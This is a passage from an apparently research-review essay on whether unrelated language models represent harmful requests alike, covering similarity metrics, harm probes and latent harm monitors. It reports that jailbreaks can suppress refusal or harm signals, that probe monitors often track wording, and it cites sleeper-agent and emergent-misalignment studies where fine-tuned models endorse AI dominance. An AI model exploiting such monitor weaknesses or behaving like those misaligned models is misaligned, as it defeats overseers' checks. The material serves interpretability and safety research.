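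Both papers therefore find that models agree much more on which items are related than on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence of growing agreement beyond the neighbourhood, but You and colleagues say that it extends to the whole space.

A later paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), weakens both positions. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the pairs of vision and language models they studied, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The supposedly global score is thus mostly a neighbour score with k = 1, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining shared links exceeded chance, but the paper did not establish a trend with model size. It also argues, against Gröger and colleagues, that calibrating the best match over all layers can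 remove a real trend, because the chance level of that maximum grows with the effective number of dimensions a model uses. In the original LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of each model alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

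Agreement about neighbours is of limited use for locating harm. Suppose harmful and harmless requests form two clusters in both models. Neighbour lists that stay inside a cluster don't depend on where the other cluster lies, so two models could match perfectly on mKNN even if their directions from harmless to harmful are unrelated. The spanning tree has to cross the gap, but it may do so with only one of its 1,023 links. A harm direction also requires the space to be reasonably straight, which matching neighbours don't guarantee. Beads on a string keep most of their neighbours when someone bends the string into a horseshoe.

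### Comparing language models with each other

All of those results compare a vision model with a language model. Two language models reading the same sentence have more in common. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that alignment between image and text models remains substantially below alignment between models of the same kind. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the overlap in neighbours between image and text models drops as the set of items grows and the number of neighbours compared (k) stays fixed, while the overlap between models of the same kind is far more stable. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of that drop to the method, because the ten nearest items are closer in a larger set and matching them requires finer distinctions. The image–text figures are therefore a poor guide to how similar Llama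 and Gemma are.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 language models from five developers, using mKNN with ten neighbours on 2,048 web texts. Layers at corresponding depths, such as a third of the way through each model, gave the texts similar neighbours across models, and layers at different depths did not. The pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. Width is unlikely to explain it, since the chance level of mKNN doesn't depend on width. A search for the best layer is also unlikely to explain it, since the pattern covers the whole grid of layer pairs.

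Wolfram and Schein give the example of a text about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of its ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The seven included a report on criminal charges in Sweden and a quiz about a baking programme, which have no obvious connection to ice climbing or to each other. Wolfram and Schein noticed that many of the neighbouring texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Later layers of the two models agreed on six of ten neighbours, from a completely different list, and Wolfram and Schein found no superficial link among those. The agreement between unrelated models is real, but in at least one case it may come from a footer that many of the texts share.

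CKA gives weaker evidence of convergence. In an informal test, one researcher ran 10,000 texts through six models with one to three billion parameters and compared them using debiased CKA, which avoids most of the inflation from width. Averaged over 81 pairs of layers, the score was between 0.05 and 0.11 for four pairs of models from different families (Llama with Pythia at two sizes, Llama with Gemma, and Gemma with Qwen), compared with 0.6 for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. None of 500 shuffles scored as high as the pairs from different families, so the similarity between families is weak but not due to chance.

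The gap between 0.6 and 0.1 probably overstates what a common developer contributes in general. The test included only one pair of models from the same family, and Zhu and colleagues showed that both descend from Llama 3.1-8B, so they share an ancestor's weights as well as a tokenizer. The averages between families may be low partly because most of the 81 pairs of layers combine different depths, where Wolfram and Schein would expect little similarity. Even so, the best pairs between families reached only about 0.2, compared with 0.91 for the best pair within Llama. The 0.91 came from the first layers of the two models, before either had done much computation, so it mainly reflects their shared vocabulary.

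### Untrained networks that agree

Shuffling estimates what models would score if their activations were unrelated, but it doesn't measure how much of the similarity comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested that by comparing untrained networks. They gave 14 language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activation at the last token of each question. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with each other, while the same networks with random weights had 0.864.

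Usama and Chang conclude that much of the observed convergence comes from the shared architecture, and that training drives models apart. Their CKA figures leave room for doubt because they are neither debiased nor calibrated by shuffling. They come from 800 questions and activations with more than 1,500 numbers each, and width inflates CKA when there are so few questions relative to it. If random networks spread their activations over more dimensions than trained ones do, this would inflate their CKA more.

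Inflation can't explain everything, because the untrained networks also shared more nearest neighbours than the trained ones (0.592 against 0.435, where chance would give about 0.01). This is probably because even a random transformer mixes together the words of its prompt, so prompts with many words in common end up close together whatever the weights are. If so, untrained networks are similar because they all reflect the wording of the prompts. Training would then move models away from the wording, which could leave them less similar overall even if they represent meaning more similarly.

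So 0.864 isn't a chance level to subtract from the trained models' score. Two trained models could have a CKA of 0.612 because they retain some of that surface similarity or because they have learned some of the same concepts. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help separate these explanations. If a trained Llama resembled a random Gemma as much as it resembled a trained Gemma, training would have given the two models nothing in common.

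In the same experiment, similarity depended heavily on the layer. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and split each model at the layer where the probe first beat chance. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models were also slightly more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the order was reversed for mathematics. These are also raw scores, but the groups of hard and easy questions were similar in size (201 and 224), and the neighbour scores showed the same pattern. The experiment did not concern harm, but if the split holds for dangerous requests too, two models could represent a request similarly at first and then diverge as they prepare their replies.

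### One dimension in a hundred

Suppose that a perfectly calibrated CKA existed and that Llama and Gemma scored 0.99. They could still have nothing in common on harm.

Let each model have 100 uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, and let 99 of them be the same in both. The last one carries harm in model A and something unrelated to harm, such as the formality of the prompt, in model B. In the four-prompt example the models shared one dimension of two, and CKA was 1/2. The same calculation now gives 99 matching entries in XᵀY, and

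CKA = 99 / (√100 × √100) = 0.99

A linear probe for harm could be perfect in model A and have an AUROC of 0.5 in model B. Shuffling doesn't help, because the 99 shared dimensions are a real similarity that no correction should remove. More prompts don't help either, because 0.99 is the true CKA and not an artefact of a small sample. The opposite is just as possible. If harm were the only dimension the models shared, CKA would be 0.01, but a monitor could still use a harm direction from one model in the other without loss.

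This result depends on the simplifying assumption that every dimension has equal variance. CKA weights each dimension by the square of its variance. If the dimension that carries harm in A and formality in B had ten times the variance of each of the others, the score would be 99/(99 + 100), or about 0.50, and the mismatch would be obvious. With a tenth of their variance, the score would be 0.9999. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports the same insensitivity to small components in image classifiers, where CKA hardly changes as researchers delete a representation's components one by one, until they reach the most significant ones. CKA can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can lower the score.

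The variance along a harm dimension depends on the prompts. The studies described here used captions from Wikipedia, web pages and exam questions, which contain few requests for help with a crime. A harm dimension varies little across such texts, so even a complete mismatch between models on that dimension would barely change the similarity score.

Adding harmful prompts gives the harm dimension more weight, but it again lets other differences between harmful and harmless prompts raise the similarity score. If half the prompts come from AdvBench and half from Alpaca, any two models that separate the halves will get a high CKA, even if they separate them only by whether a prompt ends in a full stop. This similarity would look significant against an ordinary shuffled baseline, because shuffling prompts across the halves destroys the separation. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantee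 doesn't hold for grouped items unless the shuffles respect the groups, which here would mean shuffling harmful and harmless prompts separately. Any similarity above that baseline would go beyond the split into two groups, but it could still reflect agreement about topics, such as which requests concern chemistry and which concern fraud.

A sharper test would use matched pairs of prompts, like the bomb and the bread, and compare models only on the difference between the two activations in each pair. Topic and phrasing would largely cancel out, so harm would account for much more of what remained. This test needs labelled prompts, which could also be used to fit a harm detector inside each model and check directly which prompts it flags.

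## Harm detectors fitted separately inside many models

The most direct way to check whether unrelated models can all recognise harm is to fit a new probe inside each one. Llorente-Saguer used the same method to fit probes in all twelve models studied. These were three variants each of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

### One recipe in twelve models

Each probe learned from 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. A request has an activation at every token, so Llorente-Saguer reduced them to one vector by max-pooling, which keeps the highest value that each number reaches anywhere in the request. If a two-token request has activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), the pooled vector is (4, 3). The recipe starts from the difference between the two group averages and then adjusts the direction w to increase

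average of σ(w · (x_harmful − x_harmless)), over all harmful–harmless pairs

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This is a smooth version of AUROC that also rewards small improvements, so an optimiser can work on it step by step.

The probe has to be judged on new requests, because separating the training examples perfectly would not show that it detects harm. There are only 200 training examples, and each activation has at least 896 numbers. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless requests, including some from three datasets not used in the fitting.

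The mean AUROC on this test was 0.982, and the lowest of the twelve, for the Gemma base model, was 0.970. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probes caught 80% of harmful requests on average. The plain difference between averages had almost the same AUROC (0.975) but caught only 71%. The abliterated models, which have had refusal removed, scored within 0.007 of their instruction-tuned counterparts, so what the probes detect doesn't depend on the model's ability to refuse.

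The test was also fairly easy. A random direction, with its sign chosen afterwards to fit the answers, had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the model, so the harmful and harmless requests evidently differ enough for an arbitrary direction to pick up some of the difference. At a 1% false-alarm rate, though, the random direction caught almost no harmful requests.

### Two harm directions in one layer

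Besides max-pooling, another way to read a layer is to take the activation at the last token of the prompt. Chat models receive each request inside a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The last of these tokens comes just before the reply.

Llorente-Saguer applied both readings to the four instruction-tuned models, using the same templated prompts and layer. Both gave excellent detectors, with mean AUROCs of about 0.99. But the two harm directions were 73° apart on average, ranging from 63° to 78° across models. Identical directions would be 0° apart, and random directions in spaces this large are nearly always close to 90° apart.

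Two such different directions can both work because a detector can separate the groups using only a small part of a large gap between their averages. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages are 10 units apart along one direction. Along a second direction, 73° away, they are still 10 × cos 73° = 2.9 units apart. If the requests in each group are normally distributed along the second direction with a standard deviation of 1, its AUROC is 0.98. The two measured directions each also worked on the activations from the other reading, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

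The two directions could still have been imperfect estimates of one underlying direction. To test this, Llorente-Saguer deleted the last-token direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, and then fitted new probes. AUROC dropped by 0.19 to 0.40 under the last-token reading but changed by at most 0.02 under max-pooling. So under each reading, most of the harm signal lies in one direction, but that direction differs between the two. This doesn't show whether the model has two features or one feature that looks different at different tokens. Researchers also use the last-token method to find the refusal direction, so part of the 73° angle may come from the difference between harm and refusal.

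Even within a single model, the harm direction therefore depends on the layer, tokens and fitting method used to find it. If one team max-pools Llama's activations and another reads Gemma's at the last token, their directions could fail to match even if the two models represent harm in the same way. Using the same procedure for every model avoids this problem, but any agreement then holds only for that procedure.

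### Recognising harm and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives a reason the choice of token matters so much. Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the request, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the entire request by both positions, so any difference in activations comes from what it computes between them.

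Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the informative cases are the mistakes, where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues located the clusters of refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, then checked which cluster each mistake was closer to.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last token of the prompt, requests instead clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake clustered by harm in all three models.

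They also raise another possible explanation, that the model may have misjudged these requests by the end of the prompt. The activations there would then still represent the model's judgment of harm, but that judgment would be wrong and would lead to the wrong refusals. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering to test it.

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the clusters at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two is only around 0.1, an angle of about 84°. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so they could not distinguish the two by counting refusals. They instead used a test they call reply inversion. The prompt states what a user wants to do, such as make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could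 and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is therefore an agreeable word for a harmful request and a refusing word for a harmless one.

| Steering | User wants to make a cake | User wants to make a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | |
| Subtract harmfulness direction | | No |
| Add refusal direction | No | No |

These are the worked examples in Zhao and colleagues' slides, and blank cells mark combinations the slides leave out. The harmfulness direction leads to "Sorry" when the user asks for a cake recipe and to "Certainly" when the question is whether the cake is dangerous. A direction that only promoted refusing words could not produce both answers. The refusal direction gives "No" in both columns, whether or not that is correct.

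Zhao and colleagues' finding about harmfulness is stronger than their finding about refusal. A reader objected that saying "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it, and they accepted that their refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words models use when they refuse.

Recognition of harm also seems to persist when a model stops refusing. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed, which agrees with Llorente-Saguer's result for abliterated models. The effect of jailbreaks is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to reply.

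The harmfulness direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. A probe trained on a mixture of categories learns some average of their directions, and this average depends on the mixture, which complicates any comparison between models.

### Harm or vocabulary

A probe can succeed even when the model has no concept of harm. Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints, or snapshots saved during training, of the open model OLMo 3 7B. At each one they computed harm directions from prompts in seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, with Alpaca prompts as the harmless group. The AUROC for separating the two groups was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including those near the random starting weights, although they had expected it to rise as the model learned.

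The likely reason is that activations reflect the wording of a prompt even when the weights are random, as with Usama and Chang's untrained networks. A probe can learn that "bomb" and "steal" go with one label and "recipe" and "summarise" with the other, in which case all the knowledge of harm comes from the researcher's labels.

When Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts, AUROC at the early checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then climbed unevenly over training and was high again by the end. They also used Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts, which remove the harm but keep the wording, such as the request to make a bread. The random network scored close to chance on those, and scores rose more steadily during training. So the trained model has something the random one lacks, but the standard test can't show it because the random network already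 does so well on that test.

Paraphrasing those harmless prompts raised the early scores again. It gave them a different style from the harmful prompts, and even a nearly untrained network could detect that difference. The recovery that Wang and colleagues saw after paraphrasing their harmless prompts may therefore have come partly from the change in style.

A better test compares harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) adapted Llorente-Saguer's recipe to five larger models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its key test set has 70 such pairs of requests. One pair might ask for help analysing malware during an authorised investigation and help adapting it for an attack. The probes had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.86 on these pairs, compared with 0.996 to 0.999 on the usual kind of data.

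Schwarz also trained two classifiers without a language model, using only the words or character strings in each request. They scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the usual data, so most of the probes' success there can be achieved without one. On the pairs they dropped to 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. The activations therefore contain something useful beyond word counts, though much less than a score of 0.99 would suggest.

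Schwarz set the Llama probe's threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests. At that threshold, the probe flagged all 70 harmful requests in the pairs and 69 of the 70 harmless ones, yet the harmful request scored higher in 58 of the 70 pairs. The probe responds mostly to the topic and somewhat to what the user wants done, and a single threshold can't separate the two.

Probes detect more of the distinction when they have better training data. Probes trained on such pairs had AUROCs of 0.98 or more on unseen pairs. But word-based classifiers trained on the pairs also reached 0.95, and Schwarz found no measurable gain from adding activation-based predictions to the text-based ones. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, so the harmful halves may have shared phrasing that any classifier could learn.

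### Changing the language

Translating a prompt changes its words but should not change how harmful it is. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes in Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B on English prompts, then applied them to machine translations into nine languages. They did this with two sets of prompts. The easy set took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and the hard set took similar harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest. The table gives the AUROC for some of the languages.

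| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the easy data, the English probe seems to work in every language. On the hard data, it works in English and French, does much worse in Swahili and Telugu, and is little better than guessing in Amharic.

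The English and French results support the idea that models represent more than words. These probes were trained on XSTest itself, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, which raised many false alarms on it. With suitable training examples, a linear probe can evidently distinguish killing a process from killing a person, and the distinction carries over to French, where most of the words are different.

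Poor translation explains only part of the losses. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but in Qwen the AUROC fell by 0.21 between the easy and hard data for Telugu, compared with 0.04 for Arabic and 0.02 for Vietnamese. Amharic had the worst translations, so its figure is harder to interpret. The models also split Telugu and Amharic words into many more tokens than English ones, which may weaken the signal, although Qwen splits Hindi words about as much as Amharic ones and Hindi loses far less.

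The best layers differed too. On the easy data, probes worked best at layer 13 of 28 in Qwen and layer 3 of 32 in Aya. On the hard data, the best layers were 23 in Qwen and 20 in Aya. A probe that works best at layer 3 is probably not detecting the result of much reasoning about consequences. Two teams that each pick the best layer on easy data could therefore end up comparing how two models represent alarming words.

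### Probes against the model's own refusals

A harm detector is most useful if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested whether detectors do this in 15 instruction-tuned models from four developers. The main test set has 2,248 misleadingly worded requests. The harmful ones contain slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. Some of the harmless ones have a jailbreak wrapper, and others sound alarming, like a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

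Any detector can catch more harm by flagging more requests overall. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused, and compared how much harm each one caught.

The 38 detectors tested included Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues had built on their findings. Latent Guard scores a request by how much closer its activations are to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones, averaged over all layers. Zhao and colleagues had reported that in Qwen2 it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. In the new test, reading the last token of the request, Latent Guard detected 23% of harmful requests. It did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. Llama Guard 3 detected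 40%.

A linear probe at the same token, trained on 2,000 examples per class, did better and caught 32%. A classifier trained on the same examples but using sentence embeddings (vectors that a small, separate model computes from the text) caught 33%. A large chat model's activations had almost no advantage over these embeddings, except on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument. On those requests, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and the probe was ahead in all 15 models.

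When Mishra and colleagues moved Latent Guard to the last token of the prompt, it caught 44% and beat the refusals in 12 models. But that is the token where Zhao and colleagues had located refusal, so the detector might just have been reading the model's decision early. To find out, Mishra and colleagues used requests on which two models, A and B, disagree. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's refusals on those requests, and π_BA the same for B. Then

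Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose model A refuses requests 1 and 2 and answers 3 and 4, while model B does the opposite. If both models give the four requests the same scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the scores predict A's refusals perfectly (π_AB = 1) and B's exactly backwards (π_BA = 0), and Π is 0. If each model's scores are high for the requests it refuses, both terms are 1 and Π is 1. So Π measures how closely a score follows each model's own decision, rather than a property of the request that all models represent in the same way.

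For Latent Guard, on a separate set of 1,048 requests, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. A score read directly from the model's probability of opening with a refusal had a Π of 0.45. This supports Zhao and colleagues' account of the two positions in a much larger group of models. On the reworded requests, every detector that clearly beat the refusals had a Π of at least 0.25, which is a problem for anyone who wants an independent check on a model. The request for an essay about "happy" shows the difference between the two positions. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the prompt, matching the model's mistake.

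Part of the 44% comes from crude labelling. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In their audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial, sanitised or politely evasive. The models therefore refuse more harmful requests than the measured 32%, which makes the probes at the end of the request look even weaker by comparison.

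### Different concepts behind the same score

The low Π at the end of the request is the closest any of these studies comes to evidence of something shared. The scores there behave roughly as if every model used the same measure of how bad a request looks. But a word list has a Π of exactly 0, because it gives a request the same score whichever model is about to answer. Mishra and colleagues interpret what the models share as a response to the request's wording, and the embedding classifier's nearly equal performance supports this interpretation.

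Even probes that detect more than wording could be detecting different concepts. Suppose Llama represents whether a request is illegal and Gemma represents whether someone could get hurt. A request for bomb instructions fits both concepts and a request for a recipe from Alpaca fits neither, so a probe for either concept would separate them. The two probes would differ on tax evasion, or on a dangerous but legal diet. If each probe ranks 96% of the harmful requests above every harmless one and ranks the other 4% no better than chance, its AUROC is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, the average that Llorente-Saguer found. If the two probes miss different requests, they would disagree on about 8% of the harmful ones, and their AUROCs would not show it.

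The method also produces some of the agreement. The researcher chooses the labels used to train every probe, and the fitting procedure searches hundreds or thousands of dimensions for whatever matches them. Twelve successes out of twelve therefore show only that each model keeps enough information to reproduce those labels on similar requests, which is sameness of readout, the weakest of the four senses.

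## Models that share a training history compared with models that do not

Llorente-Saguer's twelve models come from only four pretraining runs, so the twelve successful probes are closer to four independent results than to twelve. Comparing models that share more of their training with models that share less gives some idea of how much of the apparent convergence comes from shared training.

### Probes carried from a base model to its descendants

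Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the 700th number in an activation usually keeps roughly the same meaning. Researchers can therefore apply a probe fitted to the base model directly to the fine-tuned model. Doing this between Llama and Gemma would make no sense, because they don't share starting weights.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes trained on four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models, also work on their descendants. Each base model has two descendants, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation (training a student model on a teacher's outputs), using 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. Tsatsos trained the probes on matched harmful and harmless questions from XSTest and always tested them on a type of question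 missing from their training data. Their AUROC on the base models was between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On the descendants, it changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

The harm direction moved all the same. It rotated by 17° to 34° in the chat models and by 30° to 35° in the distilled ones. The rotation costs little for the same reason that two directions 73° apart could both work in one layer: a probe that is off by an angle θ still sees cos θ of the gap between the averages. If that gap is d standard deviations and both groups form round clouds of equal spread,

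AUROC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If a descendant's own probe has an AUROC of 0.92, d is about 2. An inherited probe that is 30° off keeps 87% of the gap, which still gives an AUROC of 0.89. The real probes did better than this. On the distilled models they kept 88–98% of the gap, while the angles alone predicted 82–86%. A probe responds only to movement along its own weights, and part of the rotation was probably at right angles to them.

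Tsatsos also built 38 directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so the rotation seems to be a general effect of distillation rather than one specific to harm.

The probes' tendency to flag harmless requests carried over to the distilled models. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous when run on the base models, and 38–68% when run on the distilled models. AUROC hardly fell, so the ranking of requests carried over better than the threshold did.

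Llorente-Saguer also transferred directions from base models to their descendants, using much smaller models, and found one family that was an exception. The table shows how well the base model's direction worked in the chat model. The last column shows how well the chat model's own direction worked.

| Family | Rotation | AUROC, base direction | Detection at 1% false alarms, base direction | Detection at 1% false alarms, own direction |
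|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.597 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.754 | 0.827 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.175 | 0.751 |

The formula above predicts that a 73° rotation would cut Gemma's AUROC from 0.979 to about 0.72, so the old direction kept much more of the gap than its angle suggests. But it would miss more than four in five harmful requests if used as a filter with a strict limit on false alarms. Gemma's chat model still separates harmful from harmless requests very well along its own direction, so instruction training moved the signal without erasing it. Llorente-Saguer does not settle why this happened only in Gemma.

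The angles need some caution because Llorente-Saguer computed them from unscaled activations. Tsatsos found that a few very large values dominate such angles, and for one base model and its descendants the angles ranged from about 8° to 51° across subsets of the prompts. But Gemma's loss of detection doesn't depend on how the angles are measured.

If instruction training can rotate a harm direction by 73° within one family, as it did in Gemma, a mismatch between the chat versions of Llama and Gemma doesn't show that their base models had different concepts of harm. Comparing the base models would be a fairer test of what pretraining produces.

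Directions from one model have failed, as expected, when used in unrelated models without translation. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models that researchers at Anthropic trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. Directions for detecting the trigger worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but not across base models. Since the base models' coordinates don't match, the failure doesn't show that they represented the trigger differently.

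### Separate fine-tunes of one base model

Several models can also start from one base model and then train separately on different data. Researchers can test whether such models end up with a common direction for harmful behaviour by using emergent misalignment, an effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of harm makes it harmful much more broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. They fine-tuned a chat model to write insecure code, and it went on to endorse AI dominance and extremist politics when asked about other things. Turner and colleagues got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

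In 2025 Soligo and colleagues calculated the difference between such models' average activations on misaligned and acceptable answers. Models trained on different datasets gave very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and the researchers could use these directions to suppress misalignment across models. They concluded that the models had converged on one representation of misalignment. This representation concerns harm in a model's own answers, not in the requests it receives.

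In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that how closely the directions agree depends on the training data. In an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from medical and financial advice had a mean cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a mean cosine of −0.04, which is what unrelated directions would give. When they rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the cosine between the original and rewritten versions was only 0.46 in a Qwen model of the same size. But the directions from medical advice and a dataset of harmless, unpopular aesthetic preferences (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos) had a cosine of 0.80.

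Interventions gave a similar result. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction from its activations lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The insecure-code direction therefore doesn't control misalignment in general, although it is unclear how much of the rise was specific to that direction because the comparison didn't include a random one.

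One explanation is that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated topic from task by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on harmful examples from each of the twelve combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to other topics within the same task than to other tasks within the same topic. So the direction Soligo and colleagues found may partly represent giving bad advice.

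Reversing the damage depended much less on which combination the examples came from. Aligned examples from almost any of the twelve brought misalignment down to nearly zero. This would make sense if the models had moved away from a common starting point in somewhat different directions, and any good examples pulled them back towards it.

The model's state before harmful training also seems to determine where misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tunes of one base model can therefore resemble each other because they inherited the same arrangement of prompts in activation space, even if their harmful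 training had little in common.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports datasets. In each model they ranked 368 attention heads, the units within a layer that carry information between tokens, by how much each pushed activations towards that model's misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five of all three models. Three randomly drawn lists of five would have about 0.001 heads common to all of them on average.

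These heads also affected behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs and compared the effect with that of replacing random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
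| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved them from one fine-tuned model to another, which restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred.

This is good evidence of a shared causal role, but only among closely related models. The generation tests used nine prompts, and all three datasets contain advice. Training adjusted small added matrices and left the original weights frozen, so the three models shared nearly all their weights. Some heads may also strongly affect the chosen layer regardless of the training data, which would make the overlap less surprising than the random-draw figure implies. Head 1 of layer 21 in Qwen has no counterpart in Llama, so a similar test across model families would first need a way to match their components.

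### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning gives a different test of whether models share internal representations. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write number sequences. They removed any references to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, and misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

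A simplified calculation shows why a common origin matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and fine-tuning adds a small change t to the teacher's. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jt, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared error, that step is s = ηJᵀJt, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying it by the teacher's change gives

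s · t = η |Jt|² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, then, the student cannot move against the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. The argument does not apply if the student starts with different weights, because the student's and teacher's changes are then to two unrelated sets of numbers.

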